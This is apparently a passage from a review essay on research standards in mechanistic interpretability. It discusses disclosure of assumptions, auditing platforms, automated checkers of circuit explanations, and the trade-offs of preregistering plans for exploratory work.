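- test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it, and
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

In a review by Lin and Liu, one coder examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially and four stated none. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and another three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common these practices are.

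Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and report that none of these had a dedicated section on assumptions either. But the coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not include such a section, so this result is almost no evidence about the full papers. The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions. The number of papers that substituted a performance measure for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. The support for disclosure therefore comes from the argument and the ten papers.

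The argument is useful for the study of cues because the study's patching result relies on an assumption, that a head's output from an uncued prompt removes the cue's influence without also supplying the answer. Stating this assumption would have helped reveal the missing control. But such a section can't replace the six questions, because a paper could meet all five requirements and still select and measure its heads on the same prompts.

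In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform for scrutinizing research after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. On the proposed platform, researchers could post small replications, failed attempts and criticisms of individual plots, then turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence, so that it could flag the conclusions built on a result when someone finds an error in it.

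Their draft guidelines include tests on held-out data, comparisons with randomized models, and checks that no information from the test set has influenced the analysis. They also built a small tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence on each of ten points. A toy explanation of the indirect object circuit did so on eight, but gave no evidence of testing several random starting points or checking whether ties during the search affected the result.

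The list includes robustness on held-out data, but the tool evaluates only the written explanation. A study that randomly split the prompts from 20 templates could truthfully mention held-out data and pass, so an auditor would still have to ask what the two halves shared. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses an automated evaluator that also runs a study's code. According to the write-up in one example, the results strongly supported the proposed circuit, but the circuit's measured performance was −4.2 percent of the baseline, which a reader could not have discovered from the text alone.

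### The cost to exploratory research

Researchers often find mechanisms by exploring without a plan, which strict rules could discourage. Lan and colleagues discuss the objections that standards restrict creativity, that the field is too young for them, and that its methods change too quickly. They reply that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and remain open to revision, and that basic techniques such as patching are likely to last. Lin and Liu consider the risk that authors will paste in standard paragraphs to satisfy reviewers, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a specific result could contradict.

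Researchers can answer the six questions in a paragraph or two because they already know most of the answers. But if they have spent months looking at plots, they can't count how many locations they considered. Setting aside test prompts at the start makes that count unnecessary. This leaves less data for finding the locations, which is a serious problem if the behavior is rare but a minor one if prompts are easy to write.

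Advance plans take more work and can fail for ordinary reasons. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had not stored a value that their rule needed. But their plan still left room for exploration. The failed control in Tulu led them to a second location, and they could report how they had found it. It seems reasonable to expect the six answers from every localization paper and fresh test data for any number in an abstract, and to reserve registered plans for claims that someone will act on. An exploratory paper can then report its best head as a candidate and state the size of the search.

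Disclosure can also put researchers who do it well at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues list several preset rules that their results did not meet, and a hurried reviewer may prefer a paper that lists none. If reviewers hold these disclosures against a study, researchers will learn to set fewer rules in advance or to leave out the ones their results failed to meet.
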